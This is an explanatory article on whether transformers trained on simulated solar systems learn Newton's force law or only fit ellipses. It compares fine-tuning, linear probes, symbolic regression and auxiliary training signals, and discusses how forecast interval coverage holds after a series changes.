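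### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planets are a good test of whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying rule. Johannes Kepler could predict their positions from the shapes of their orbits, which are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these shapes with a law of force,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The law also answers questions that have nothing to do with predicting the next position.

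In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets, at intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A coordinate of 60 AU has no token, so the model can't predict it, whatever it has learned.

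Within this range, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would already score about 0.998, judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report for simple baselines. Comparing the model's error with that baseline's is more informative. The model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller when predicting one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

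Some of these forecasts require no knowledge of physics. The simulation leaves out the attraction between planets, so every orbit repeats exactly, and a model that copied earlier positions would forecast well once the context contained a full orbit. But a thousand weekly observations cover only 19 years, and Neptune takes 165 years to go round the Sun. For the outer planets, the model has to extend a curve when the context contains only part of it.

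To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. In one experiment, they gave it the correct force vectors for 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In another, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems, plus two positions from each of 1,000 test systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions for the test systems. Five samples of 1,000 predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not include the distance between the bodies.

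For comparison, an "oracle" received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the task is feasible with the right information.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned transformer. A better explanation for the varying formulas is that the transformer's predictions don't follow any short formula, so the search found a different poor fit each time. Under either explanation, the transformer failed to apply Newton's law.

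The transformer's lack of information about the planets' masses is unlikely to explain its failure. The oracle received the masses directly, whereas the transformer couldn't have worked them out from the positions, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. But in the solar-system experiment, the researchers scaled the forces separately for each planet, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

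A smaller experiment tested language models that reason in writing. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. They were told that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces. The masses within one system don't change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant. In the published example prompt, two of the known values are 0.00002908 and 0.00002909, and multiplying each by its squared distance gives 0.0212. The models could have found the rule this way, but most of their predictions across five solar systems were poor. All three models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and we can't conclude much about newer models from such a small experiment.

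### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit model had encoded the relevant physics and that fine-tuning damaged it. They repeated the experiment but left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on one of its deep layers. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with parameters outside the training range.

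| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

After full fine-tuning, the neurons whose weights had changed most carried less information about speed and distance, but as much information about mass as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbits a star of the same mass. When the examples vary so little, a network can fit them without using the features it would need for other data.

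This criticism of the solar-system experiment is fair, but it doesn't apply to the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which used thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and still produced wrong laws.

A correlation of 0.91 also isn't specific to Newton's law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the distance itself has a correlation of −0.96 with $1/r^2$, so a probe that found only a rough encoding of distance could score well. Symbolic regression on the probe's output did find a $1/r^2$ term, but the star's mass appeared in a separate, added term, whereas in Newton's law it multiplies $1/r^2$.

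The two studies are compatible because they test different claims. The probe shows that information closely related to force is easy to read from the network, while fine-tuning shows that the network doesn't readily turn this information into a general rule when it learns a new task. Neither result shows what the network uses to predict orbits.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had been trained to simulate a supernova but predicted it poorly. A probe on the unchanged activations estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. The fine-tuned network must have gained most of this accuracy from the new examples.

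### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why the orbit model didn't learn the force law. The model's 7,000 bins start out as unrelated random vectors, so it has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. The published model had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Because the model couldn't locate a planet precisely, it couldn't compute an accurate distance or force.

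Using fewer bins helps. In a toy series with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the part of the coordinate that the probe missed followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

The researchers then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves instead of on bins. At first, these models failed at long forecasts. A model that forecasts many steps has to continue from its own slightly wrong outputs, but these models had trained only on exact positions. Small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding moderate noise to the training contexts largely fixed this, because the model learned to continue from imperfect positions.

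What the models represented depended on how much of the past they could use. When a model received 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it received only two, the force reached 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. Two positions are just enough for an approximate version of Newton's method:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2 .$$

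The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star, whose mass is $M$.

The force probe on the original orbit model had a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83. That is lower than Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found in the models they describe as fitting ellipses. The test orbits were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But decoding force fairly accurately from a model is clearly not enough to show that the model predicts by computing forces.

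A model that has learned the form of a law can apply it to new conditions only if it can also infer the new parameter values. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that a model with Newton's law could cope with situations entirely unlike its training data, whereas one that fits curves could not. But every orbit in their training data was around the same star, with $GM=1$, and two positions aren't enough to show how strongly a path bends. Around a star twice as heavy, the two-position model would therefore probably predict only half the correct bending. A model with a longer context could at least detect the difference.

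### Teaching a model some physics

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra training signals make orbit forecasts more robust. In one test, they trained a transformer to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, alongside its usual predictions, but didn't use this extra output when forecasting. Over five training runs, the extra task lowered the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². Training the model to output a quantity that isn't conserved gave an error of 2.02 AU², so adding just any extra task isn't enough. But when the versions with and without angular momentum also received velocities and masses, their errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.23 AU² respectively, and the version with angular momentum had the lower error in only three of the five runs.

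Another training objective was for the network to predict how its own representation of a planet would change from one step to the next. The table shows the mean squared error in AU² for a model that predicts positions relative to the star.

| Test | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orbits, 128 future steps | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Very elongated orbits | 1.63 | 0.76 |
| Separate test with 400 steps | 16.61 | 5.00 |

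The signal helped most where the task was hardest, but the forecasts there were still unreliable. An error of 5 AU² means that they were typically off by more than 2 AU, even though the elongated orbits were within the training range, where they were rare.

Christou and colleagues also found that physical consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. Adding information about how the bodies move relative to each other cut the error on ordinary orbits from 0.20 to 0.06, but the forecast orbits conserved angular momentum less well.

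### When the process changes

The same study shows that a model can have the right kind of equation and still fail. One of its models estimates the position and speed of a damped pendulum from two images, then forecasts its motion with a learned equation. Its error in acceleration was 0.41 on the pendulum it was trained on, compared with 10.12 for a model without the equation. With a longer rod, its error rose almost sevenfold to 2.74, though it was still much more accurate than the model without the equation. The error rose because a pendulum's acceleration depends on the length of its rod, and the model had no information about the change in length.

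Models that forecast real series have the same problem. In the tests by Ashok and colleagues, both language models and time-series models did much worse when variables went outside their historical range. On the deliberately hard periods of GIFT-Eval-CTX, however, the time-series foundation model TimesFM-3 clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast, while the language models did not. Not all of these periods involve a change in the underlying process, so the results can't show how the models would do after one.

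Testing a model on data recorded after its training rules out memorised outcomes, but it shows whether the model can handle a changed process only if the process changed in the meantime. GPT-3 did well on the three later series that Gruver and colleagues tried, but they chose those series for their dates, not because the underlying process had changed.

Researchers usually stop training when a model's error on new data from the training system is lowest, but they may also miss the point at which the model is best on other systems. In their study of transfer operators, Bao and colleagues tracked their small transformers' errors throughout training. The error on new data from the training system fell, rose and fell again. The error on unfamiliar systems went through a similar cycle, but earlier.

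### Do the intervals still hold?

A forecast that becomes less accurate after a series changes could still be useful if its intervals widened accordingly. Suppose the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so an 80 per cent interval extends 1.28 on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation doubles and the interval stays the same, its coverage, the share of outcomes inside it, drops to 48 per cent. If instead the level of the series rises by 1 while the forecast and interval stay the same, coverage drops to 60 per cent.

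Average coverage over a long period can hide a drop in coverage after a change. Suppose a model's 80 per cent prediction intervals contain 84 per cent of outcomes in the calm nine-tenths of the period and 48 per cent in the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is about 80 per cent, so the intervals look well calibrated, even though they miss about half the outcomes when people need them most. Coverage after a change therefore has to be measured separately.

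A large drop in interval coverage can be detected with few forecasts. Out of 25 independent forecasts, about 20 outcomes should fall inside an 80 per cent interval, give or take 2. If the true coverage has dropped to 48 per cent, only about 12 will. A drop to 75 per cent would take several hundred forecasts to detect. Successive forecasts of the same series often have correlated errors, so in practice more forecasts are needed.

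### When is a heuristic good enough?

A model can be useful without learning the true law. In experiments by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, the models with long contexts represented ellipses best and also made the best long-range forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Copying outperformed several foundation models on chaotic systems. A business that forecasts a strongly seasonal series for next month may have no reason to prefer a model that has learned the underlying law.

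This argument is convincing when someone knows the conditions a heuristic depends on and can tell when they no longer hold. For a copier, one warning sign is the distance to its best match, which grows when the series behaves in a new way. This distance can be measured before the outcome is known, whereas coverage can be checked only afterwards, which for a yearly forecast means a year later. Researchers usually don't know what to monitor in a large network, which is one practical reason to look for the mechanism.

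A heuristic also becomes unreliable when people use it for a new purpose. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the networks' top prediction was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Such errors would matter for judging who is winning.

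The most direct check is to test the model on deliberately changed data, provided that the change affects what the test measures. Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass and checked the direction of the predicted forces. But the force points at the star whatever its mass, so this test can't show whether the model has learned how mass matters. The best model's forces weren't very accurate either, with an average agreement with the true direction of 0.41 (the cosine of about 66 degrees), where 1 is perfect. A good result on a suitable test is a reason to trust the model on changes of about the same kind and size.

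Every such test should include simple baselines, because a model that does worse than a naive forecast after a change shouldn't be used under the new conditions, however well it did before. Beating the baseline shows only that the model is better than a very simple method. If the model's prediction intervals contain the actual values as often as they should, that supports trust in its stated uncertainty, but only under the conditions tested.

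Intervening on the claimed mechanism can support predictions about untested cases. If an orbit model computes forces, doubling its internal value for the distance should reduce the bend in the predicted path to a quarter. Probes can't establish that effect. Even when an intervention succeeds, the result holds only while the network uses the same mechanism, and the network may switch to another on unfamiliar data. Chronos, for example, seems to continue local trends when the context is too short for copying. Researchers therefore have to repeat the intervention on the unfamiliar data.
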